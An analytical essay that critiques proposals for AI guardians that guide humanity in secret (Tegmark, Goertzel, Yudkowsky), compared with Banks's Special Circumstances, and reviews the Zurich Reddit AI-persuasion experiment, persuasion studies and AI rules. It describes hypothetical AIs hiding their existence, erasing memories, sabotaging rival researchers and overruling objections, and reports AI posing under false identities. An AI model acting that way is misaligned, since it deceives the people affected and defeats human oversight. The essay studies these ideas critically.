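Boucher and McAvan, of Deakin University in Australia, make the most serious charge against the admirers. They argue that AI companies are asking the public to accept job losses and social upheaval, to be followed by an age of abundance run by superintelligent machines. In their view, the companies' leaders need a story that makes the upheaval acceptable, and the Culture novels supply one by combining an attractive picture of the age of abundance with an organization that does evil so that good may come of it.

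The paper connects this to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides when an emergency suspends the normal rules. On this reading, the name "Special Circumstances" implies that the normal rules don't apply, and technology leaders can learn from it to treat their own conduct as a similar exception.

Boucher and McAvan support the charge with arithmetic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that the far future could contain 10<sup>58</sup> digital lives. The ten billion people who may be alive at mid-century would be one part in 10<sup>48</sup> of that total. Someone who wanted only to maximize the number of happy lives could therefore excuse almost any harm to living people that made that future slightly more likely. Boucher and McAvan call the implications genocidal.

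The danger they describe is real, and the Culture's defence of its own good works has the same structure. Particular people are harmed first, the benefit comes later, and those who caused the harm judge whether it was worth it. But the arithmetic doesn't describe Amodei's essay, which covers only the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Amodei writes that leaving poor countries behind would be "a terrible moral failure", which suggests that people alive now matter a good deal to him.

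A company that puts people out of work isn't doing what SC does either. Boucher and McAvan quote OpenAI's charter, which openly defines its goal as machines that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Office workers never agreed to this, so the objection from consent applies. But they can read the charter, join a union, or vote for a party that promises to tax or restrict the machines. The low castes of Chel had no such chance, because they didn't know there was a plan.

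The paper claims only limited influence for the novels. It says that science fiction is not "strictly determinative" and that it works as a ready-made justification. Even this claim needs evidence that somebody used it to justify something. A memo in which an executive defended a harmful decision by citing Banks would be good evidence, but a reading list is not, since people can enjoy a novel without approving of what its characters do. The paper's own examples also weaken its claim. The investor Peter Thiel prefers Asimov, Heinlein, Stephenson and Tolkien, and his fellow investor Marc Andreessen just Tolkien, yet the paper places both in the same movement as Musk. If readers of Tolkien reach the same politics without reading Banks, his novels can't explain much of it.

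Boucher and McAvan's reading of Musk goes furthest beyond the evidence. They infer from the name of his family office, Excession, that he sees himself as a superior intellect who manipulates both the coming machines and the American president. But the object in the novel *Excession* doesn't reform or rule anyone, and they point out that it doesn't treat the Culture as the Culture treats the Affront.

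These critics accuse others of misreading the Culture, but they also make factual mistakes. They say that Musk named two rockets after ships in *Excession*, but the vessels are floating platforms on which his rockets land, and their names, *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, come from *The Player of Games*. They write that a marshal kills Nicosar, the emperor of Azad, by shooting at Gurgeh, but the fatal shot comes from Nicosar's own weapon. SC's drone deflects the shot in both versions, so their point about trickery still holds, but their version omits that the emperor chose to attack. They also blame the empire's collapse on his death, while a note in Heath's essay blames his defeat in the game, though ordinary Azadians saw neither event.

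Boucher and McAvan make a more important mistake about SC's purpose. They present SC as a campaign against "carbon fascists", whom they define as anyone who ranks living things above digital minds, and say that it aims to push such societies back technologically. In the passage Heath quotes from *Use of Weapons*, the term means people who think that only human experience has value in itself. SC acted against torture and conquest in Azad and against caste on Chel, and neither operation had much to do with the status of machines. Most readers would share SC's aims, which makes it a more tempting model than Boucher and McAvan suggest.

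The admirers' quoted remarks don't show whether they have been tempted. An interviewer could learn more from asking them whether SC was right to blackmail Gurgeh than from any company name.

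## Proposals for an AI that guides humanity in secret

Amodei wants AI to help people mostly in the open, but other writers have described a hidden guardian, an AI that guides people for their own good while concealing its influence or its existence. Max Tegmark described the purest version in 2017 and did not recommend it. Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004 and Ben Goertzel in 2011 proposed guardians that people would know about, and both favoured building one, though Goertzel was reluctant. Their proposals are still relevant to secrecy because both rely on predicting what people would accept instead of asking them.

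### The protector god

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a dozen futures that advanced AI might bring. In one, a "protector god" with almost unlimited knowledge and power makes people as happy as it can. It acts only in ways that preserve "our feeling of being in control of our own destiny", and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found, also lists a "benevolent dictator", an AI that everybody knows is in charge and most people are glad to have.

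Tegmark suggests that a protector god in the 1930s might have given Hitler a fatal stroke once it understood his intentions. It could also prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck, or give someone the idea for a useful invention while they slept.

Such a guardian could arise from the book's opening story, in which a secret team at a technology company builds an AI named Prometheus. In the opening, which Nautilus published, team members build a reputation as hopeless dreamers so that even their colleagues won't suspect how close they are to succeeding. Tegmark writes that if the team later gave up control to Prometheus, it might hide and erase people's knowledge of its existence.

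Tegmark lists several drawbacks of a hidden guardian. Some believers would object to a machine that competes with God, though others might like its resemblance to God. The guardian would have to allow some suffering it could prevent, because a world without accidents would reveal its existence. It could share only technology that people were able to reinvent with a few hints, so theirs would be much cruder than its own. It might even hold back their science to avoid detection. Tegmark ends the chapter by asking readers which future they want, and reports that his friends could not agree on one.

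He illustrates the suffering it would allow with the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers let German submarines attack convoys they could have saved, because saving every convoy would have revealed that Britain was reading German messages. The comparison is too favourable to the protector god. The codebreakers were hiding from an enemy, whereas the protector god has none and hides from the people it protects in order to keep them happy. The codebreakers also worked for a government that Parliament could dismiss, and their secret came out in the 1970s. If the protector god withholds a cure for leukaemia because no doctor is yet close to finding one, children will die to preserve other people's feeling of being in charge.

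Tegmark also describes a "gatekeeper", an idea he credits to his friend Anthony Aguirre. Its only goal is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, and it interferes with human life as little as that goal allows. It would begin by spreading ideas praising human self-determination. If some researchers still tried to build a superintelligence, it would discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of their discoveries. It would do nothing to stop a famine or a genocide.

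### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Tegmark considers the protector god similar to a machine that Goertzel (2011) proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, except that Goertzel's machine does not hide. Goertzel, an AI researcher, fears that technology is making mass destruction cheaper and easier for small groups, and that governments are too slow to keep watch. He proposes an AI about as far above human intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages, and would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, and people would use the time before then to work out what that AI should be like.

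He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. Children also know that they have a nanny. The AI nanny would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its instructions.

Goertzel supports the idea reluctantly. He calls it "odious", but says the same of government, which he thinks people need anyway. He presents the article as an invitation to think about the plan and look for better ones. In a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also allows for a nanny that would hold back much more intelligent machines for ever.

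People could know all about this guardian without having agreed to it. Goertzel says that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate, or one party would have to install it "without asking everybody else's permission". He imagines someone asking what would happen if a fatal flaw came to light soon after the launch, when nobody could undo it, and answers only "Oops."

His main protection for ordinary people is to give the nanny a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance". This comes close to requiring openness, but the nanny wouldn't have to tell anyone anything. It could act in secret whenever it predicted that no large majority would object, even if half of humanity would.

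Goertzel thinks a nanny would be far easier to build safely than an AI that keeps improving itself, because it would hardly change after launch. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites a reply in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggest that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. They seem to be right about the hardest problem, which is giving the AI the right goals. A machine that controls the world's robots needs them even if it never rewrites its own code, and Goertzel concedes that specifying them precisely is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution".

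### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004) had earlier tried to address the problem of consent directly in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this could tell him, let him look inside, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Yudkowsky only lists these options, but a hidden guardian would move the diamond. Fred would then get what he wanted and conclude that he is good at guessing, so he might bet more on the next pair of boxes.

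Yudkowsky says Fred's decision was to take box A, but his *volition*, what he would have chosen if he had known the facts, was to take box B. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everybody alive. An AI would model each person's mind and estimate what that person would want if they knew more, thought for longer, were more like the person they hope to be, and had grown up further among other people. It would then look for wishes that these improved versions of people strongly agreed on. If nearly all of them wanted to prevent a nuclear war but disagreed about religion, the AI would prevent the war and leave religion alone.

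The proposal includes several safeguards. The AI should discount wishes that contradict themselves or that it cannot predict reliably. It should also consider how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the actual person, which Yudkowsky calls distance. He initially wanted the AI to need much less agreement to stop something than to start it, but he soon decided that this rule might not belong in the starting design. Before launch, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

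Yudkowsky thinks people should not override each other's stated decisions. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", his friend should stop there, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of running their lives. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred was protesting. But he exempts the AI from this rule, writing "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies", because he thinks a machine that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it anyway would be little better than a murder weapon.

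That is a good reason for a machine to refuse some requests, but a much weaker one for it to overrule Fred's objections to what it is doing to him. The exemption makes sense only if the AI predicts people far better than a politician does and has no urge to meddle. A politician would claim both things too, and Fred can't check whether either is true of the AI.

Yudkowsky did not want this AI to conceal its existence. He hoped it would run the world by a few background rules that people could learn and understand. But when a correspondent asked what would happen if somebody disagreed with it, he replied that silence might be a suitable answer. He thought that if the AI argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, it "would hurt us", because people ought to work out their own philosophies. People would therefore see what the AI did without learning why, like parents who are told that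 their child has been refused a school place but are given no reasons to challenge on appeal.

Coherent extrapolated volition was Yudkowsky's plan in 2004, though he warned that he might abandon it within a year. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which sets out his later view, calls it far too difficult for a first attempt and recommends starting with an AI that performs limited tasks. In a note he added in 2023, he said that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try it at all.

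The same note credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in one proposal for combining people's wishes, which he could do because the proposal was public. Under that proposal, representatives of different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, one of them, chosen at random, gets complete control. Suppose that one person in a hundred wants to put everybody else in hell, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. Failure to agree then gives the others a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, which is slightly worse on average than nothing. They would give the sadists almost anything to avoid that risk. Yudkowsky accepted that anyone who could miss this point, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to build the system.

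### Whether a prediction can replace consent

A surgeon who operates on an unconscious crash victim relies on a kind of extrapolated consent, assuming that the patient would agree. The assumption is acceptable because the patient can't answer and the operation can't wait, and the surgeon has to explain what happened once the patient wakes up. A hidden guardian would assume the consent of people who are awake and able to answer, and it would never explain what it had done.

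People's stated views are currently discouraging for anyone building such an AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that most of 2,000 American adults surveyed that autumn did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such rules, and poll answers are hardly considered judgements. Even so, a developer who dismissed these answers by claiming that the public would think differently if it knew more would sound like the politician Yudkowsky distrusts.

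The idea of extrapolation does respond to a real problem, though. Conitzer imagines humans who faithfully serve ants according to the ants' own concepts. The humans help with things an ant can ask for, such as building bridges and defending the nest, but the ants still fare badly, presumably because they have interests they lack the concepts to express. An AI that did only what people already knew how to ask for might fail them in the same way. But humans can learn new concepts, and an AI able to work out what they would want after fifty years of reflection could presumably teach them some of what they were missing.

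The improved versions of people might also want actual people to make their own decisions. Yudkowsky allows for this, since his AI should replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against it. If the AI worked as he intended, it might begin by announcing what it was and asking whether to continue.

### A guardian built at home

A real AI guardian would come from a company or government within the society it was going to steer, whereas Special Circumstances comes from outside. The guardian's developers could therefore ask people for consent before building it, through elections, treaties or public inquiries. The *Arbitrary* could not ask humans whether they wanted contact without making contact, so the objection that people have not consented is stronger against the developers than against the Culture.

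It weakens only if people really are asked. Every country could hold a referendum and vote to build a guardian that would then erase all memory of the vote, so that everyone could enjoy its help without feeling like a pet. Those voters would have consented, like Odysseus when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. But the sailors remembered the agreement and untied him afterwards. After the referendum, nobody would remember that there was an arrangement to end, and the voters' grandchildren would never have agreed to it.

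The objection from secrecy becomes much stronger. The Chelgrians eventually learned who had interfered with their election, and Iranians learned about the CIA. A guardian that could edit memories and hold back any science that might expose it would never be found out. People would also learn the wrong lessons from their own history. If the guardian quietly averted an accidental nuclear war every twenty years, historians would record a run of lucky escapes and generals would conclude that their safety procedures worked. The weapons would stay on alert, and people would be badly prepared for the day the guardian failed.

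Accountability suffers for a similar reason. In *Excession*, other Minds could at least oppose the plotters, whereas Goertzel's nanny would stop anyone from building a machine able to challenge it, and the gatekeeper exists solely to prevent rivals. A single guardian without rivals has nobody to correct it, although preventing rivals is sensible in that two superintelligences at war could destroy everything. The Last Judge solves this only partly, and only briefly, because the judge's power ends at the launch.

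Citizens of the Culture can leave it, but people would have nowhere to escape a guardian with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it would be bad to be the pets of superintelligent machines even if they treated us well. He draws on republican political thought, which holds that a slave with a kind master is still a slave because the master could turn cruel at any time. Luck tests this argument by applying it to God, who is also supposed to be far more intelligent than people. Most believers would deny that God's care enslaves them, but they also think God cannot turn cruel, which nobody can say about software.

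Vint thought the Culture a poor model for any actual government because Banks could simply make most Minds kind. Yudkowsky gives examples of how easily a real machine could go wrong. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces, having learned to pursue smiles instead of happiness. A guardian with slightly wrong goals that also knew how to hide would be more dangerous than one that made such an obvious error, because life under it would feel ordinary, just as it would under a good hidden guardian.

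The objection from knowledge is weaker against an AI guardian in one respect. SC misjudged a species descended from predators, while an AI trained on human writing would have read more about people than any person has. But Contact could study many civilizations and learn from its failures with some of them. Humanity has one planet and no control group, so a guardian would have no earlier record to show that its methods worked, and it might have no chance to learn from its first great mistake. The lack of a record probably matters more than the extra reading.

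Only the objection from self-interest is clearly weaker here, and only when applied to the machine itself. The Culture needs good works to enjoy its comforts with a clear conscience, whereas Goertzel points out that greed and the corrupting effect of power are facts about human psychology that nobody has to build into an AI. Still, his AI nanny would have orders to suppress anything that interfered with its work, and Tegmark's protector god might keep people ignorant to stay hidden. Both would therefore sometimes have to put their own position ahead of the people they served.

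The charge of self-interest applies more directly to whoever builds the guardian. Goertzel imagines developers hiding a password that makes the nanny obey them alone. He thinks the fear of being tortured for it by rivals might deter them, but he puts more faith in an open, international project. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anybody else. That principle is hard to keep in practice. The Arbital page suggests that the project's contributors might approve or reject the final result, in case most of humanity turned out to be selfish. A commenter there adds that people could also argue over whether to weigh everyone's wishes equally, by present influence, or with the dead included. Anyone who settled that argument in private would hold a large share of the power.

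### The arithmetic of a hundred interventions

Secrecy changes the results even if the guardian means well. Suppose the guardian intervenes a hundred times. Ninety-five interventions do 1 unit of good each, and the other five do 30 units of harm each. That adds up to 95 units of good and 150 of harm, a net loss of 55.

Now suppose the AI announces each intervention, and that on average people catch half of the harmful ones early enough to limit the damage to 3 units each. The 2.5 they catch do 7.5 units of harm and the rest do 75, so the total harm falls to 82.5. The net gain is 12.5, minus any good lost when people refuse help that would have worked.

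The loss from refusals could be large, since people turn down vaccines and might turn down a guardian's advice simply because of where it came from. In this example, secrecy becomes the better policy only if refusals destroy more than 71 per cent of the good. That threshold is much lower if the mistakes are smaller or rarer.

| Interventions | Net result in secret | Net result if disclosed, before refusals | Good that refusals could destroy before secrecy did better |
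|---|---|---|---|
| 95 helpful, 5 harmful at 30 units each | −55 | 12.5 | 71% |
| 95 helpful, 5 harmful at 10 units each | 45 | 62.5 | 18% |
| 99 helpful, 1 harmful at 30 units | 69 | 82.5 | 14% |

So a guardian has the best case for secrecy if it hardly ever makes a serious mistake. But outsiders could confirm this only by examining what it had done, so it would have to act openly for a long time to earn the right to secrecy.

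The figures are invented. The assumption that people would catch half of a superintelligent machine's mistakes favours disclosure, because they might catch far fewer, and disclosure breaks even in the first row only if they catch slightly more than two in five. The table also leaves out the harmful interventions that refusals would sometimes block, and this omission favours secrecy. Finally, the example treats each mistake as separate, but a flaw in the guardian's goals could spoil all hundred interventions.

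### When disclosure would spoil the help

Some help works only if people don't know about it. If the governments of nuclear powers learned that a guardian would stop any nuclear war, they might threaten one another more freely, as a driver with good insurance may take less care. In that case, telling them would cause some of the crises the guardian was meant to prevent. This argument for secrecy is stronger than the one about embarrassing a few experts, and it also applies to bomb plots and bank panics. However, even if the guardian stays hidden, generals who see wars repeatedly fail to start will wrongly conclude that threats are safe, so secrecy only delays the carelessness.

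Tegmark gives a different reason for secrecy, which is that it lets people believe their efforts matter. His protector god hides from people for this reason. Under his benevolent dictator, whose rule is known, people can have anything they ask for, and many find their lives pleasant but meaningless. Nobody needs to do science, because the AI has already done it, and every remaining challenge is a kind of game. He compares their fate to a Julian Barnes story in which a man in heaven indulges every desire, grows bored and asks to cease existing.

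The worry is serious, but it may overstate how much people need to be indispensable. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still devote their lives to chess. Medical research is a harder case because its value lies in the cure. Imagine a biologist who spends twenty years developing a vaccine while the guardian, which has had the formula all along, gives her occasional hints. She dies proud of her work. The guardian has protected her sense of purpose by letting people die of the disease for those twenty years. If she had known, she would very likely have asked for the formula on the first day.

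The protector god also preserves only a feeling of control. A toddler with a toy steering wheel in the back of a car enjoys the same feeling, and her parents do no harm by letting her. But an adult who found out that his steering wheel had never been connected to anything would have good reason to complain, even if he had arrived safely.

### Whether the policy could be public

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls held that everybody must be able to know and accept the basic principles of a just society as public rules. He was opposing the view, defended by Henry Sidgwick in 1874, that it can sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that people who believe this should keep the belief to themselves. Bernard Williams later named this attitude "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, and the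 name would also suit the attitude of Special Circumstances.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein turned Rawls's idea into a practical test in *Nudge* (2008), a book about steering people's choices without forbidding anything. They say a government should not adopt a policy it could not or would not defend publicly to its own citizens. Many forms of influence pass this test. For example, an employer can enrol workers in a pension automatically, tell them why, explain how to leave, and still find that most stay.

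The test allows some actions to be secret at the time. A council can send food inspectors to restaurants without warning, because the owners know that inspections happen, who carries them out and how to contest a bad report. Advance notice would let owners clean up just for the inspection. Similarly, a known guardian could keep quiet about a bomb plot until it had stopped the bombers, then publish what it had done. Such secrecy need last only as long as the danger, and it is enough for most cases in which disclosure would undermine the help.

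Tegmark's protector god cannot pass Thaler and Sunstein's publicity test, because anyone who defended it in public would reveal that it existed. The god might reply that people would approve if they understood, which is close to the test Goertzel gives his AI nanny. But then the god decides what people would say, without anyone hearing from them. Thaler and Sunstein want officials to face the prospect of objections from actual citizens.

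Thaler and Sunstein are inclined to reject subliminal advertising against crime or heavy drinking, even if a government openly declares its use, because nobody can monitor an invisible influence. The same objection would apply if a government announced that a guardian existed and would influence people in ways they could not notice. To meet this objection, the guardian would have to let outsiders examine its individual interventions afterwards and switch it off if they disapproved.

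## Undisclosed AI persuasion on Reddit, and the rules against it

People have already changed their minds after arguing with AI they took for human, though nobody has built a hidden AI guardian. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum and counted how many people the arguments persuaded. The experiment did on a very small scale what Special Circumstances does to whole planets, but the forum's members found out in April 2025 and, unlike the Azadians, were able to complain.

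### What the researchers did

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards its writer a "delta", named after the mathematical symbol for change. The researchers used these awards to measure success.

Reports differ on how many accounts the researchers used. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* gives 34, while heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* mentions 13. The difference is the 21 accounts that Reddit's automatic spam filters "shadowbanned", hiding their comments without telling the researchers. Together the accounts made more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

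In many of these comments, the AI claimed a personal history that gave it authority on the subject. It posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a second AI model guessed the member's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the first model could tailor its argument. The programmer Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers checked each comment for harmful or unethical content before posting it, so they apparently didn't consider the false identities unethical.

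The AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

### The justification and the response

The researchers revealed the experiment themselves, in an email to the forum's moderators. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes their apology for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They said the subject was so important to society that they had to do the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They also said an ethics committee had approved their approach and that asking for consent beforehand was impractical.

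The moderators told the members on 26 April and called the experiment "psychological manipulation". According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they said people do not visit the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". The moderators had helped more than a dozen academic teams with their research, and pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using old posts from the forum without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed to it.

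Reddit banned the accounts and said it was considering legal action. Ben Lee, its top lawyer, condemned the project on moral and legal grounds in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The university at first stood by its approval of the study, although it had given the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university then promised a detailed investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

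Giving up publication kept the researchers from benefiting from what they had done, but it also meant that they had deceived members for knowledge that nobody would properly publish. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemned the study without reservation, though they support experiments of this general kind. Their position seems right. The public needs to know how well machines can persuade people, and the researchers could have found a better way to learn it.

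### How much the results prove

No independent experts reviewed the researchers' findings, including the "three to six times" figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it describes people who had asked strangers to change their minds, and they may be easier to persuade than people who had not asked.

The comparison with human commenters is also hard to interpret. Many people on a forum write a single hasty line, while the AI wrote a full argument every time. The AI's invented biographies add to the difficulty, because someone who awarded a delta to a supposed rape survivor may have been moved by the claimed experience, and a human liar might have done just as well with the same story. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the AI's success came from its arguments and how much came from lying about who was making them.

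A delta also records what a person says on the day. Nobody checked whether members still held their new opinions a month later.

### The experiment beside Special Circumstances

Members of r/changemyview had agreed to let other people try to change their minds. They had not agreed to argue with a machine or take part in research, and the forum's rules gave them good reason to expect neither. The researchers treated this limited consent as permission for much more, as SC did when Gurgeh agreed to play in a tournament and it used him to overthrow a government.

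On secrecy, the researchers behaved better than SC. They hid the comments' author and purpose, but they confessed within weeks of finishing, apparently without anyone having caught them. SC never told Gurgeh that his blackmailer worked for it. The researchers also faced stronger checks than anyone outside the Culture has ever been able to impose on SC. Their employer could warn them, Reddit could ban them and the press could embarrass them. Reddit's spam filters automatically hid some of the accounts during the experiment, but the other checks worked only after it was over.

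SC and the Zurich team differ most in whom they meant to help. SC claims that its interventions benefit the society it manipulates. The Zurich team meant to help the public by informing it about a danger. It didn't claim that subreddit members would be better off with new opinions, and its AI argued against whatever each member believed. The experiment resembles the *Arbitrary*'s treatment of Earth, where people who had not volunteered supplied evidence for decisions about others.

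Some deception in research is defensible when the knowledge is valuable and the experiment would fail without it. If the AI had labelled its comments, members might have answered differently. But the moderators could have asked for volunteers and told them that they would meet an AI that would not identify itself sometime in the next few months. Members who disliked the idea could then have stayed out. The experiment might have been less realistic, and asking permission would have meant accepting that the moderators might refuse.

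### How persuasive AI is now

In a later and much larger study, people agreed to take part but did not know whether they would be talking to a human or an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The paper first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the retitled version adds a follow-up from September.

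In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about fourteen minutes with someone trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows the change in ratings after allowing for any change in the comparison group.

| Human persuaders | Change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
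|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The expert debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them received coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but it still beat them.

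The AI won mostly by writing more. It replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the team made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

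These results show that hearing dozens of plausible claims in fourteen minutes often persuades people. They do not show that AI understands people as deeply as the Minds are supposed to. This kind of persuasion is less impressive than the skill Banks imagined, but it may be more worrying, because a machine can do it without being wise or even accurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The sums were small, but they show that the AI affected what people did with money as well as how they answered a questionnaire.

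Most of the effect did not last. When the team questioned participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

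### Persuading a person and steering a society

An AI that can move one person's opinion by thirteen points for an afternoon may not be able to sway a whole country. It must first get people to talk to it, and few will spend fourteen minutes discussing policy with a stranger unless someone pays them. Those who do will then talk to their families, read other arguments and hear from the other side, which may also use AI. A lasting shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale also does not mean that 1.9 per cent of voters would change their vote.

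However, SC brought down Azad by working on one game player and one emperor, not by persuading the public. A machine trying to change a government's policy might likewise do better to advise a minister every day than to argue with millions of voters. None of these experiments tested that. A minister would have experts, rivals and a career to consider, but would also come to trust a daily adviser more than people trust a stranger after a single chat. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations make the effect last or grow.

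They also identify a kind of influence that doesn't require an AI to win any particular argument. If both sides in an election use the same company's AI to write to voters, the company can affect the result by deciding which positions its AI will defend and how well, even though both campaigns have equal access. Its power would resemble that of the Minds, who control most of what the Culture's citizens can learn about foreign affairs.

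### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Some of the companies with this power have published rules for their models. Anthropic released *Claude’s Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. The document, whose main author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, describes the character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It mostly explains what good judgement would require and sets few absolute prohibitions.

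*Claude's Constitution* treats honesty as almost absolute. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone" it is talking to, although it may keep its opinions to itself. It may try to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that fit the facts, but it may not exploit their psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was influencing them, or expects that they would be upset to find out, the January text counts that as a warning sign of manipulation. This applies the publicity requirement to a single conversation, and SC's treatment of Gurgeh would fail it.

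For now, Anthropic ranks human oversight above the rest of Claude's ethics, because training is imperfect and a model could therefore have bad values without knowing it. Claude should not undermine the people entitled to correct or stop it, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". SC's Minds work on the opposite principle. They intervened on Chel because they were confident, and nobody outside the Culture could stop them.

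Anthropic says that its constitution covers the models it offers to the general public, and that some models for specialized uses "don’t fully fit" it. An AI built for a secret service would very likely be a specialized model. The constitution's honesty rules apply only to what Claude itself sincerely asserts, so a novelist may ask it to write a liar's dialogue. Whether Claude should help someone deceive a third party depends on a separate judgement about harm.

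Claude can only judge harm from what it knows. According to later press reports, the Zurich researchers falsely told one of their AI models that the forum's members had consented. A model that refuses to deceive people can still help deceive them if its user lies to it first, just as Gurgeh unknowingly helped to overthrow an empire.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that a model should help people make their own best decisions, which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda". A September 2025 version added a promise that OpenAI would not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want a few people to control AI or receive all its benefits.

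Unlike a rule against lying, a rule against agendas covers manipulation that involves no falsehood. On the night walk, Flere-Imsaho manipulated Gurgeh without showing him anything false. An AI could do the same to a voter by choosing only facts that favour one party.

But the agenda might belong to the company. Under OpenAI's chain of command, a model should put the company's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product with it, then those of the user. This is sensible if the company is trying to stop users from making weapons. It doesn't protect people if the company itself wants to steer them, because the company writes the rule and can change it. Similarly, Flere-Imsaho was loyally carrying out SC's agenda rather than a private one.

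### Whether the EU bans manipulation that helps people

A law can bind a company even if the company changes its own rules. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must seriously weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

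The ban covers systems that learn to manipulate people even if nobody intended it. For example, an AI might learn during training that flattering anxious people keeps them talking. Its maker could be liable if serious harm was likely and the maker had not taken suitable precautions. The developers of an AI that guides people in secret could not escape the ban by saying that the AI came up with the plan itself.

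But the last condition exempts most benevolent manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding on courts, give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Users may feel some discomfort, but the Commission sees no significant harm and places the chatbot outside the ban, without requiring that users know about the technique.

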